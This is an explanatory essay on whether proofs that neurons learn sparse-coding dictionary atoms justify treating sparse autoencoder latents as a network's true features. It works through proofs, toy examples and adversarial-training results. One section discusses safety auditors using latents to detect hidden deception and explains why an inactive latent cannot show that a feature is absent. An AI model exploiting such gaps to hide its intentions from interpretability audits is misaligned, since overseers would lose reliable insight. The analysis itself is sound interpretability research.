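# Do proofs that neurons learn dictionary atoms justify sparse autoencoder features?

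## What are the two kinds of dictionary recovery, and why would one support the other?

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and the values of those units rarely show what information the network holds. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers fit to the recorded values of one layer. It rewrites each record as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Some of these directions match things a person can name. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports one in a small language model that is active almost only on apostrophes. Interpretability researchers call such directions the network's features. Calling them that assumes more than the fit shows, because a list of directions can rebuild the records well without being the list that the network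 itself uses.

Several theorems cover data in which each example is a sparse combination of hidden vectors, meaning that it contains only a few vectors from a larger set, called a dictionary. They show that, under stated conditions, gradient descent, the standard training method, turns the individual units of a small network towards those vectors. If networks provably learn the dictionary behind their data, then there may really be a dictionary inside a network for a sparse autoencoder to find.

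### The sparse coding model

Both lines of work describe data with one equation:

x = Mz + ξ

The input x is a list of d numbers. The matrix M is the dictionary, and its columns are fixed vectors called atoms. The code z lists how much of each atom the input contains, and most of its entries are zero. The last term, ξ, is noise.

Three atoms in a plane are enough to show how this works. Give each atom length 1 and set them 120° apart:

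M₁ = (1, 0), M₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), M₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The code z = (0, 2, 0) then produces, without noise, the input x = (−1, 1.73). Anyone who knows M can recover the code by taking the inner product of x with each atom, which gives (−1, 2, −1), and replacing the negative numbers with zero. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the same arrangement to show when this readout works and when it fails. It is exact whenever a single atom is present. When all three are present in equal amounts, they cancel and x is the zero vector, so no method can distinguish this code from the code (0, 0, 0). Mixtures of two atoms are only partly recovered. For example, the code (2, 1, 0) gives inner products of 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the readout understates M₁ and misses M₂.

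Overlap between the atoms causes these failures. A dictionary is incoherent if every pair of its atoms has a cosine similarity near zero. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, require the inner product of any two unit-length atoms to stay below μ/√d, where a smaller μ is stricter. The three atoms in the plane overlap by 0.5 in absolute value, and no other arrangement does better. The Welch bound states that for D unit vectors in d dimensions, with D larger than d, the largest overlap is at least √((D − d)/(d(D − 1))). This minimum can be small in high dimensions. For 16,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions it is about 0.03, which allows far more nearly perpendicular directions than there are dimensions.

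A network layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Shi and colleagues add the condition that some decoder can still recover the features. They also distinguish superposition from polysemanticity, where a neuron responds to several unrelated things. If two features lie on perpendicular directions at 45° to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions don't overlap. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence of superposition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis", and that dictionary methods can find interpretable directions even without it.

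### From image patches to language models

In the 1990s, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field posed the problem of learning a dictionary and a sparse code for each data vector from the vectors alone, by minimising the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the codes. Arora and colleagues recount that, on patches of images, this method produced atoms resembling Gabor filters, the small oriented stripe patterns known from the brain's primary visual cortex. Theorists later asked when such methods provably find the true M, and Arora and colleagues gave efficient algorithms that do so for incoherent dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions.

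Other researchers applied sparse coding to the internal vectors of language systems. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, trace this work back well before the current wave. In 2015 Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. People asked to spot the odd word out in a group succeeded 57% of the time when the groups were based on the raw vectors and 71% when they were based on the sparse ones. Yun and colleagues did something similar in 2021 with BERT, an early transformer. In 2023 Cunningham and colleagues, and separately Bricken and colleagues, fitted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to language-model activations. The gain was mostly in scale, because classical sparse coding runs a search for every new vector, while an SAE computes the code in a single pass.

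### Two procedures side by side

The main example of recovery by a network's own neurons is *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020). Allen-Zhu and Li generate inputs x = Mz + ξ from a dictionary M that they choose. In the main case its atoms are perpendicular, and each input uses on the order of √d atoms or fewer. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of the code z. They train a two-layer network by gradient descent from random weights, giving it only the inputs and labels, not M or z. Each neuron's weight vector has as many entries as x, so it can be compared directly with the columns of M, and they prove that after training the weights align with atoms up to a small residue. They wanted to explain why tiny changes to an input can fool a trained network, not to justify an interpretability method.

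An SAE enters only after training is over. Cunningham and colleagues took finished language models from the Pythia family and recorded activations, chiefly from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. In the smaller model this vector h has 512 entries. The SAE learns to rebuild h. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give as their baseline, with h for the recorded vector and c for its code, the encoder and decoder are

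c = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec c + b_pre

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the b terms are learned offsets. Each entry of c is the value of one latent, a hidden unit of the SAE, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that this latent writes in activation space. Training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖c‖₁

where ‖c‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the latents and λ sets the price of using them. The readout from the three-atom example is already an SAE of this kind, with the atoms as both encoder rows and decoder columns and with all offsets at zero.

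The penalty, known as L1, is a substitute for the number of active latents, which researchers care about but which changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. An SAE could lower L1 without changing its reconstruction by halving its latent values and doubling its decoder columns, so training usually holds the columns at length 1, as Barez and colleagues explain. L1 also makes latent values too small. If h has length t and lies exactly along one latent's column, the loss (t − c)² + λc is smallest when the latent's value c is t − λ/2, rather than t. Gao and colleagues avoid this with TopK, an encoder that keeps the k largest latents, sets the rest to zero and needs only the squared error as its loss. They used it to train an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

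| | Recovery by the network's neurons | Recovery by an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| What training adjusts | the network under study | a separate autoencoder; the network stays fixed |
| Data | inputs x, with labels | recorded activations h |
| Objective | predict the label | rebuild h from few latents |
| Where the directions appear | neuron weights, in input space | decoder columns, in activation space |
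| True dictionary | known, because the theorist chose it | assumed to exist, unknown |

### The inference that would join them

An argument from the theorems about neurons to the reading of SAE latents has to pass through five claims:

1. The data are sparse combinations of atoms.
2. Training makes the network's neurons learn those atoms.
3. A layer's activations are therefore sparse combinations of fixed directions, one for each atom.
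4. An SAE fitted to the activations finds those directions.
5. The network computes its output with them.

The recovery proofs assume that data are built from atoms, so none of them establishes that real data are. Allen-Zhu and Li defend this assumption by pointing to the long use of sparse coding for images, text and speech. Klindt and colleagues call the idea that hidden variables generate the data "somewhat controversial", and note that many researchers would accept only the weaker view that one can extract features from data.

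Neuron-level recovery theorems like Allen-Zhu and Li's address the claim that neurons learn dictionary atoms. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) similarly proves that, under non-negative activations and an energy limit, the best possible encoder of sparse hidden variables has neurons that each align with one variable. The proof describes the optimum but does not establish whether gradient descent reaches it.

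Getting from neurons to activations is easy if the atoms are perpendicular, the code z has no negative entries, each neuron's weight vector is exactly one atom, and there is no noise or offset. The activations are then z itself, so every atom has its own neuron and an SAE has little left to discover. Researchers want an SAE when several atoms share neurons and an atom's activation direction (the pattern across the layer when that atom is present) does not lie along a single neuron.

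Klindt and colleagues' version of the joining argument does not go through individual neurons. In it, a network trained to classify recovers the hidden variables up to a linear map, which sends each variable to a fixed direction in the activations. Sparse coding then separates the directions, and interpretability scores substitute for the missing ground truth. As an illustration, they added an image-recognition network's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum came close to its activations for a picture of both. Ten further examples gave similar results, while the same test on raw pixels showed no significant effect. This is suggestive, but it tests only two conspicuous objects at a time, which is much easier than adding up everything a layer represents. The linearity result also assumes that the map from hidden variables to activations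 is invertible, whereas an SAE is most needed when the layer has fewer dimensions than there are variables. A linear map of that shape can be inverted only on sparse codes, if at all.

Recovery theorems for SAEs address the fourth claim, and they take the sparse structure of h as given. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery as the codes become extremely sparse, and *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) also gives a provable recovery result. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is "poorly understood" whether SAEs in practice learn dictionaries that allow only one sparse code for each activation. A low loss does not show that they do. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly by spreading its directions densely through the space, without finding any structure.

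If the two bodies of theory connect at all, they connect through the claim about activations. A neuron-level theorem reaches a conclusion about weight vectors in input space, while an SAE theorem assumes that activations are sparse combinations of directions in activation space. The neuron-level result therefore supports the SAE only if it implies the SAE theorem's assumptions: few enough directions are active at once, their overlaps are small enough, and the sparse sum leaves little of the activation unexplained.

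Neither kind of theorem shows that the network computes with the directions. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-step scale. Identifying a direction ranks below showing that the network behaves the same when its activations are replaced by the reconstruction, which ranks below showing that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. Experiments have to supply that evidence, and the early results were mixed. Cunningham and colleagues needed to edit fewer SAE directions than principal components (the directions of greatest variance) to shift a model's answers on a simple grammatical task. But when Gao and colleagues substituted their 16-million-latent reconstruction into GPT-4, its language-modelling loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

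### What an auditor needs from the inference

The strength of this chain matters to anyone who uses latents to check whether a model is safe. Barez and colleagues argue that the tasks that most need mechanistic methods include detecting intentions that a model's outputs hide, such as deception, and verifying that a capability is absent, which behavioural tests cannot do. Suppose an auditor finds a latent that is active on text about concealing information, and it stays inactive throughout a test. This is reassuring only if every relevant feature of the network has its own latent, and that latent is active whenever the feature is. The method of Cunningham and colleagues aims to meet the first condition by learning a direction close to each of the network's features. The second condition can fail even when a feature has a fitting latent. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for words starting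 with "s" that is inactive on "short" because a latent for that particular word activates instead.

Positive findings depend less on recovery theorems, because an auditor who suspects that a latent drives some behaviour can remove its direction from the activations and watch what changes. There is no matching test for absence, since nobody can remove a direction that the dictionary lacks. Good scores on the usual evaluations cannot replace such a test. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several of those evaluations. Retraining an SAE from a different random start often preserves fewer than half of its features, and Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present the features as one valid approximate decomposition of the activations rather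 than as the true features.

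## What do the neuron-level theorems prove?

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, in the setting they study, training gives every atom at least one neuron whose weight vector is nearly a multiple of that atom. But they also show that most neurons don't align with any atom, and that ordinary training adds a dense mixture, a small sum over very many atoms, to the weights. These results depend on data, a network and a training schedule that they chose with a proof in mind.

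### Data in which atoms are worth learning

Allen-Zhu and Li's perpendicular dictionary has as many unit-length atoms as dimensions. They state that their results extend to incoherent dictionaries, but they prefer the perpendicular case because it rules out overlap between atoms as the source of the dense mixture. The entries of the code z are independent and symmetric around zero. Each is either zero or has an absolute value between 1/√k and 1, where k is the number of atoms in an input, up to a constant factor.

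Suppose d is 10,000 and k is 28, which is close to d^0.36, the value used in the main theorems. If every unspecified constant is 1, a given atom appears in about 0.3% of inputs, usually with a coefficient near the minimum of 0.19. The coefficient reaches 1 in about one input in 10,000. Without noise, a typical input has a length of about 1.

The label is

y = sign(u·z)

where the vector u gives every atom a weight of similar size. Without noise, a linear classifier could compute this label, and a network could succeed without separating the atoms. But the model allows the noise ξ to be longer than the signal Mz. A linear classifier adds up the noise along all 10,000 atoms, and the total can drown the signal. Along any single atom, noise of length 1 amounts to only about 0.01, far below the smallest nonzero coefficient of 0.19. A network that checks each atom separately and ignores small values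 can therefore remove most of the noise before it adds up the evidence.

### A network with a threshold raised by hand

The network has m = d^(1+c₀) neurons, where c₀ is a small positive constant, and computes

f(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(wᵢ·x − b) − ReLU(−wᵢ·x − b)]

A neuron outputs zero when wᵢ·x lies between −b and b, and otherwise its output has the same sign as wᵢ·x. Allen-Zhu and Li add a little random noise before each ReLU, which smooths the gradient and simplifies the proof. They fix every output weight at 1 and train only the weight vectors wᵢ. The training objective is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), plus a penalty on long weight vectors. The logistic loss is small when f(x) is large in magnitude and has the same sign as y.

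Allen-Zhu and Li set the threshold b by a schedule instead of letting gradient descent learn it. They start it near the largest coefficients in the random weights, raise it by a fixed amount at every step and stop just below 1/√k, the smallest nonzero coefficient. They defend this schedule by showing that activations in a real image network also become sparser during training. They also say that gradient descent would raise the threshold by itself if the noise had large enough spikes along single atoms, but they omit the proof. The schedule still helps considerably, because its final threshold separates real coefficients from noise, and setting that threshold requires knowing k.

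The theorem requires polynomially many training examples in d, with an unspecified exponent, and a correspondingly small step size η. Its description of the weights holds from about d^1.01/η steps to d^(log d)/η steps, an upper limit that grows faster than any polynomial in d. Training longer within that range therefore neither undoes the recovery nor removes the dense mixture.

### The weights after training

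Theorem 5.2 describes each neuron's weight vector as

wᵢ = Σ_{j∈Nᵢ} αᵢⱼuⱼMⱼ + Σ_{j∉Nᵢ} βᵢⱼuⱼMⱼ

Any vector can be written in this form, because d perpendicular atoms span the whole space. The theorem adds bounds on the coefficients. Nᵢ is the set of atoms that may have large coefficients in neuron i. Its size stays below a constant however large d becomes, and the random starting weights determine which atoms it contains. For all other atoms, the coefficient βᵢⱼ is smaller than k/d^(1−c), where c is at most 0.001. For a number of neurons that is at least a constant times d, Nᵢ contains exactly one atom, and its coefficient αᵢⱼ is larger than d^(−c).

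Without the factors of d^c, which are close to 1, and up to scaling, a neuron that holds the single atom Mⱼ looks like this:

wᵢ ≈ Mⱼ + (k/d) Σ_{l≠j} uₗMₗ

The sum on the right is the dense mixture. The theorem also bounds the average of the βᵢⱼ from below at roughly k/d, so the mixture must be present. The upper bound alone would allow it to be absent.

In the example, each of the other 9,999 atoms has a coefficient of about 0.003. Their sum is a vector of length 0.28, so the neuron's cosine similarity with its atom is about 0.96. When d grows to a million and k stays at d^0.36, the cosine rises to 0.99. The improvement is much slower for denser codes. With k = d^0.499, the largest value in the data model, that vector's length shrinks only as d^(−0.001), and the cosine at a million dimensions would still be about 0.7. The claim that weights align with atoms is therefore about the limit as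 d grows, and convergence can be very slow.

These neurons have nevertheless moved far from their starting weights. In the example, even the neuron that will learn an atom starts with a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 to it. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, across the whole network, the correlation between the trained and starting weights goes to zero as d grows. Many theorems about wide networks instead cover "lazy" training, in which the weights hardly leave their random starting values. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that such a theorem may explain why training converges without explaining how a network learns features.

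### Most neurons hold no atom

The theorem guarantees that a constant multiple of d neurons have a single atom each. The network has d^(1+c₀) neurons, so the guaranteed share is of order d^(−c₀), which goes to zero as d grows.

In the paper's appendix, Lemma B.2 counts, for each atom, the neurons whose random start favours that atom clearly enough for them to keep it, and Theorem C.2 shows that they do keep it. Every atom has at least one such neuron, and the number per atom grows slowly with d. Theorem 5.2, as stated in the main text, doesn't guarantee that every atom is covered. It gives a multiple of d single-atom neurons, which could in principle all have learned the same few atoms.

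Lemma B.2 also limits how many neurons could ever develop a large coefficient on a given atom. Summed over all atoms, this limit is at most of order d^(1+0.2c₀). The share of neurons that hold any atom is therefore at most of order d^(−0.8c₀), so it also goes to zero. For most neurons the set Nᵢ is empty, which is consistent with Theorem 5.2 because the theorem gives only an upper bound on the set's size. In their overview of the appendix, Allen-Zhu and Li write that "most neurons" become one atom plus a dense mixture, but this contradicts their own counts.

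Neurons without an atom almost always output zero, because their weights consist entirely of small coefficients. Lemma C.19 implies that their wᵢ·x stays below a tenth of the threshold on all but a vanishing share of inputs. The neurons that do respond are rarely polysemantic, which is more than Theorem 5.2 guarantees. A random start is much less likely to favour two atoms at once than a single atom, and the probabilities in the appendix imply that neurons with several large atoms are a vanishing minority of those with at least one.

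All of these shares describe the limit of large d. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest thinking of c₀ as 0.0001. Even with a million dimensions, a share of d^(−c₀) is then still about 0.999, so the theorem can't be used to predict how many neurons in a layer of realistic size would hold an atom.

### How one atom takes over a neuron

The proof follows each neuron from its random start. Let σ₀ be the typical size of a starting coefficient and d the number of atoms. With d = 10,000, the largest coefficient in most neurons is no more than about 4.3σ₀. The proof singles out the few neurons with a slightly larger one, in which exactly one squared coefficient exceeds 2.02σ₀² log d and all the others are below 2.01σ₀² log d. Allen-Zhu and Li compare such a start to a winning lottery ticket. The largest coefficient in such a neuron starts at least about a quarter of one per cent larger than any other.

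The threshold b starts inside this narrow gap. From there, the lead grows in a loop:

1. When the favoured atom is present at full strength, it lifts wᵢ·x over the threshold. No other single atom is enough.
2. Gradient descent changes a neuron only through the examples on which it is active. It adds to the neuron's weights an average of these inputs, each multiplied by its label.
3. The favoured atom is present in most of these inputs, and its sign tends to agree with the label. Its contributions therefore add up. The other atoms appear independently, with positive and negative signs, so their contributions mostly cancel.
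4. The favoured coefficient grows by an amount proportional to η/d at each step, and the other coefficients grow by a vanishing fraction of that.
5. The threshold rises too, but the proof sets its speed to at most a twentieth of the favoured coefficient's. The favoured atom stays above the threshold while the others fall further below it, and the neuron becomes more selective.

The network's accuracy stays at around 50% throughout this phase, so the neurons settle on their atoms before the network can predict anything. Once the loss begins to fall, the proof has to rule out a few neurons outgrowing the rest. It shows that all neurons with a strong coefficient on the same atom receive nearly the same push, so each neuron with a clear head start stays within a constant factor of the largest one. The penalty on long weight vectors keeps them all bounded.

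This loop depends mainly on two assumptions about the data. One is that no two atoms usually appear together. If they did, the second atom would no longer cancel from the average, and the neuron would pick up both. The other is that all entries of u have similar sizes, which ensures that every atom gets a neuron. A neuron is pushed towards an atom only because the label depends on that atom. If an atom had weight zero in u, its sign would be unrelated to the label and its contributions would cancel like the others.

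The argument is also asymptotic. With 10,000 dimensions, the favoured coefficient's lead is worth about 0.01σ₀, while the other atoms and the noise make wᵢ·x vary by about σ₀, so the lead would be too small to detect. It grows in proportion to √(log d), and with these constants it becomes decisive only when d is astronomically large. Real networks may well separate atoms at ordinary sizes, but this proof would not explain it.

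### Where the dense mixture comes from

The vector Mu = ΣⱼuⱼMⱼ contains every atom, weighted by its importance for the label. At each step, a neuron moves along this vector by an amount proportional to the average, over the examples on which it is active, of

ℓ′ · y · (u·z)

where ℓ′ is a positive number that is larger for examples that the network predicts badly. Since y is the sign of u·z, the product y(u·z) is never negative. Every example that activates the neuron thus pushes it a little towards Mu, and only the weight penalty pulls it back.

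Gradient descent pushes neurons towards Mu even though Mu alone fails as a classifier because of the noise. Each update depends only on whether a small step in some direction lowers the loss at the current weights, and a small step towards Mu always does. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, the mixture would accumulate even if every neuron started as an exact atom. More data would not prevent this either, since they prove that the resulting weakness persists with infinitely many examples.

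Allen-Zhu and Li point out that a network without the mixture would fit the data just as well, since it is also a global minimum of the training objective, but gradient descent leads to a different minimum. In their setting, someone who knew only that a clean solution is optimal would have predicted the trained weights wrongly. This is a reason for caution about theorems that describe only the best possible solution, such as the one in *Complete or Sparse*.

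The mixture has little effect on ordinary inputs because each contains only a few of the mixture's atoms. In the example, its inner product with a typical input is about 0.003. An artificial input of length 1 that points along the mixture gives 0.28, about a hundred times as much. An attacker can exploit this by adding a small multiple of −y·Mu to each input. Theorem 5.1 shows that a perturbation slightly shorter than 1/√k, or 0.19 in the example, makes the network misclassify almost every input, even though it classifies almost all unperturbed inputs correctly. The direction of the attack depends only on the dictionary and the label, so the same attack works equally well against a network trained from a different random start.

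### What adversarial training removes

Adversarial training alters each training input to mislead the current network, then trains the network on the altered inputs. Theorem 5.3 applies this to a network that has already gone through ordinary training. One simple way to alter the inputs is the fast gradient method, which moves each input a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial training with this method makes the network robust to every perturbation of length up to 1/k^(0.5+c), including perturbations the method would never produce.

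The sum of all squared weight changes is a vanishing fraction of the sum of all squared weights. The large atoms therefore stay in place, and training removes only a small part of each weight vector. Allen-Zhu and Li call this feature purification and identify the removed part as the dense mixture.

The theorem does not prove that the purified weights are exact atoms. Allen-Zhu and Li explain in a footnote that it covers any method of altering inputs, including poor ones that a network could withstand while keeping some of the mixture, so they cannot determine the final weights. With a good method, the proven robustness implies only that the mixture no longer affects the network's output. It could still be present in neurons where it makes no difference to that output.

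The theorems also prove that a model with fixed features could not have become robust in this way. The fixed-feature model is the neural tangent kernel, which keeps the network's random starting features and learns only how to combine them linearly. Even with perpendicular atoms, no noise and far smaller perturbations, it fails on about half or more of the inputs. Learning the atoms is therefore not one of several equally good solutions, at least when robustness matters.

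### Measurements on image networks

In 2020 Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the same pattern in two types of image-recognition network, AlexNet and ResNet, which they trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After ordinary training, a 34-layer ResNet classified 93.9% of test images correctly, but 0.0% under each of four attacks. Adversarial training against one of these attacks then raised accuracy under attack to 42.2% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 65.5%.

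They then compared the neurons' weights at different stages. Their principle predicts that, for most neurons, the starting weights have low cosine similarity to the trained weights, for instance below 0.2, and that the weights before and after adversarial training have high similarity, for instance above 0.8. They report that measurements on both networks fit this prediction.

For ResNet they tested one layer at a time. They froze the layers below it in an adversarially trained network, gave that layer and all later ones new random weights, and trained these first in the ordinary way and then adversarially. After the ordinary training, robust accuracy was still 0%, although the frozen layers kept their robust weights. They ended the adversarial stage as soon as the network matched its original robust accuracy, because neurons could otherwise drift far or even swap places. This precaution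 is sensible, but it also raises the chance of small changes, which the theory predicted.

Another test came closer to the sparse coding model. Allen-Zhu and Li rebuilt 100 images as sparse combinations of first-layer weight vectors. The combinations were sparser with weights from adversarially trained networks than with weights from ordinarily trained ones, and for AlexNet, examples of reconstructed images used on average about 4% or fewer of the available vectors. Perturbations that fooled ordinarily trained networks needed denser combinations than those that fooled adversarially trained ones, as one would expect if the former pointed along dense mixtures.

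None of these experiments tests whether neurons recover atoms, because photographs have no known dictionary to compare a neuron's weights with. The results support the account in which adversarial training makes a network much more robust by slightly correcting each weight vector. The claims that these vectors are atoms of the image data and that the correction removes a mixture of other atoms remain interpretations.

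### Recovery by a sparse-coding algorithm

Arora and colleagues prove a more exact form of recovery, but for an algorithm designed only to find the dictionary. The algorithm uses no labels. It alternates between computing a sparse code for each input with its current estimate of the dictionary and updating that estimate to reduce the reconstruction error.

If the true codes were known, this error would be shaped like a bowl with the true dictionary at the bottom, but it has no such simple shape when both the dictionary and the codes are unknown. Arora and colleagues show that each step still points roughly towards the true dictionary, even though the algorithm computes it from imperfect codes. The distance between every estimated column and its atom then shrinks by a constant factor per step until it is of order √(k/d), which is about 0.05 in the example with 10,000 dimensions. A modified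 update, which removes the influence of the column it is changing, makes the remaining error negligible.

The guarantee requires a warm start, in which each column begins within a small multiple of 1/log d of its atom. For 10,000 dimensions, this means a distance well below 0.11 if the multiple is small. Two random vectors of length 1 are about 1.4 apart, so random starting values do not qualify. Arora and colleagues find the starting values with a separate algorithm that estimates the atoms by reweighting the data according to pairs of samples. The complete procedure therefore needs no prior knowledge of the dictionary, but it is no longer plain gradient descent.

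Allen-Zhu and Li regard their random start as the main advance over such results, but their own result is more limited in other ways. The algorithm of Arora and colleagues handles more atoms than dimensions and needs only pairwise independence between the nonzero entries of the code. It can also approach the atoms almost exactly, whereas ordinary training in Allen-Zhu and Li's network always leaves a dense mixture. Arora and colleagues call their algorithm "neurally plausible" because a simple neural circuit could store the dictionary in its connections and carry out the updates. This does not show that a network trained to predict labels would find the same atoms.

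### The assumptions side by side

The table lists what each proof assumes, except in the last row. D is the number of atoms, and μ measures how much they may overlap.

| | Allen-Zhu and Li | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | D = d perpendicular atoms | incoherent atoms; D may exceed d by a constant factor |
| Code | independent, symmetric entries; nonzero sizes between 1/√k and 1 | nonzero entries pairwise independent, zero on average, with a minimum size |
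| Atoms per input | order k, with k below about √d | at most order √d/(μ log d) |
| Noise | may be longer than the signal | Gaussian and smaller than the signal; the proofs leave it out |
| Labels | sign of u·z, with similar weight on every atom | none |
| Learner | two-layer ReLU network with d^(1+c₀) neurons and output weights fixed at 1 | alternating updates of codes and dictionary |
| Threshold | the same for all neurons, raised by hand to just below 1/√k | no hand-raised neuron threshold |
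| Starting point | small random weights | every column already close to its atom, thanks to a separate algorithm |
| Result | every atom has a neuron, with a dense mixture added; most neurons hold no atom | every column ends within order √(k/d) of its atom, or closer with the modified update |

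## What follows for an autoencoder fitted to the network in the theorem?

Suppose a researcher records the hidden-layer activations of the network in the theorem and fits an SAE to them. Allen-Zhu and Li describe this network's weights and accuracy but not its activations, so the derivation below is not theirs, although it uses only their definitions and bounds. It shows that each atom appears in the activations as a pattern over a few neurons, and that an SAE could find these patterns. But a pattern's direction changes with the atom's coefficient, and the layer is so wide that its neurons separate the atoms without an SAE.

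### From weight vectors to activation directions

Start with neurons that each hold exactly one atom, and leave out the noise and the dense mixture. Neuron i then has the weight vector aᵢMⱼ, where the strength aᵢ is a positive number. Because the atoms are perpendicular and have length 1, the inner product with the input depends on only one entry of the code:

wᵢ·x = aᵢzⱼ

When zⱼ is positive, the neuron's activation is

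hᵢ = ReLU(aᵢzⱼ − b)

Collect these values for all neurons that hold atom j, write zeros for all other neurons, and call the resulting vector pⱼ(zⱼ). This is the atom's pattern in activation space. A negative coefficient of the same size produces the pattern with its sign reversed, because the neurons in this network are symmetric. The activations of the whole layer are the sum of the patterns of all atoms present:

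h = Σⱼ sign(zⱼ) pⱼ(|zⱼ|)

In the example with 10,000 atoms, about 28 patterns are present at a time. No neuron belongs to two patterns, so the patterns of different atoms are perpendicular. Each pattern also covers very few neurons. For a network with slightly more neurons than atoms, Allen-Zhu and Li put the limit at d^0.01 neurons per atom, which, ignoring constants, is less than 2 even when the dimension d is a million.

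A perfect SAE would return the directions of these patterns. It would need two latents for each atom, one for positive and one for negative coefficients, because latent values are never negative. Its decoder columns have one entry per neuron, whereas the columns of M have one entry per input coordinate, so nobody can compare the two directly. To map a decoder column v back to input space, multiply each neuron's weight vector by that neuron's entry in v and add the results:

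Σᵢ vᵢwᵢ = (Σᵢ vᵢaᵢ) Mⱼ

The sum is a multiple of the atom. This step uses the network's weights, which play no part in fitting the SAE. A researcher without the weights could instead average all inputs on which the latent is active. The other atoms' coefficients are positive as often as negative, so those atoms cancel and the average points along Mⱼ.

Input noise changes little in this account. A neuron that holds only atom j picks up only the noise along Mⱼ, and all neurons with that atom pick up the same amount. This has the same effect as a small change in the coefficient zⱼ, about 0.01 in the example.

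### One atom, several directions

The pattern pⱼ(zⱼ) would have a fixed direction if the threshold b were zero. With a positive threshold, its direction usually bends as the coefficient changes. Take a layer of three neurons with b = 0.2. The first two hold atom 1 with strengths 1 and 0.5, and the third holds atom 2. When only atom 1 is present, the activations are:

| z₁ | h | Length of h | Cosine with h at z₁ = 1 |
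|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.3, 0) | 0.85 | 1 |
| 0.5 | (0.3, 0.05, 0) | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.10 | 0.94 |

The threshold subtracts 0.2 from each neuron's response, which is a larger share of the weaker response. Once z₁ falls to 0.4, the weaker neuron outputs zero and the activations lie along the first neuron's axis.

A single decoder column can add only multiples of one direction. If the column points along (0.8, 0.3, 0), it misses 4% of the squared length of h when z₁ is 0.5, and 12% when z₁ is 0.3. The SAE's offset b_pre can't correct this, because it is the same for every input and the bend appears only when atom 1 is present.

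A wide SAE can reduce the error with a second latent along (1, 0, 0). If only one of the two can be active at a time, the new latent fits better for coefficients between 0.2 and about 0.51, and the original latent fits better above that. Someone who looked at the inputs that activate each latent would find that one responds to weak occurrences of the atom and the other to strong occurrences of the same atom.

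The L1 penalty can reward further splitting. With decoder columns of length 1, the latent values needed to write h exactly sum to at least the length of h, and they reach this minimum only if some column points exactly along h. At z₁ = 0.5, the two columns above can write h exactly with latent values that sum to 0.309, while a third column pointing along h would need only 0.304. This reduces the penalty by less than 2%, so a real SAE might well lower its loss more by using the latent elsewhere.

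In this network, a researcher could detect the split by mapping the columns back through the weights. The column (1, 0, 0) maps to M₁, and the column along (0.8, 0.3, 0) maps to 1.11 M₁, so both point along the same atom even though they point in different directions in activation space.

Bending also distorts the code. When z₁ falls from 1 to 0.5, the length of h falls from 0.85 to 0.30, and coefficients of 0.2 or less have no effect on h. Latent values can therefore rank the occurrences of an atom by strength, but their ratios don't match those of the true coefficients.

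The example exaggerates the bending that the theorem allows among its best neurons. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that neurons with a clear head start on an atom reach a strength of at least 2√k·b. The smallest nonzero coefficient is 1/√k, so whenever the atom is present, aᵢzⱼ is at least 2b and these neurons stay on. With k = 28 and b = 0.2, the minimum strength would be 2.1, while the example uses strengths of 1 and 0.5.

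Subtracting b still changes the pattern's direction slightly. For two such neurons, the patterns at any two coefficients have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 or more, and for any number of them it is at least 0.94. The theorem also allows weaker neurons with the same atom, which can switch off at small coefficients, as the second neuron does in the example.

### Shared neurons and the dense mixture

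When a neuron's weights combine several atoms, the activation pattern for an input is no longer the sum of the patterns its atoms produce separately. For instance, a fourth neuron in the example with the weight vector 0.5M₁ + 0.5M₂ would have an activation of 0.3 when either atom appears alone with a coefficient of 1. Both atoms together would give 0.8 instead of 0.6, because the neuron subtracts its threshold only once. At coefficients of 0.3, neither atom would activate the neuron alone, but together they would give 0.1.

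An SAE could lower its error by adding a latent for the pair, even though the dictionary has no atom for that pair. It would probably gain little from doing so on the theorem's data, because neurons with several atoms are a vanishing minority of those that hold any, and the atoms appear independently. In the example with 10,000 atoms, two given atoms appear together in about 8 inputs per million.

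The dense mixture barely changes the activations on ordinary inputs, so an SAE fitted to them would gain almost nothing by representing it.

Mapping a decoder column back through the weights reintroduces the mixture, because every weight vector in the sum contains it. In the example, the result has a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with the atom. Averaging the inputs on which the latent is active largely avoids this error, because the inputs don't contain the mixture.

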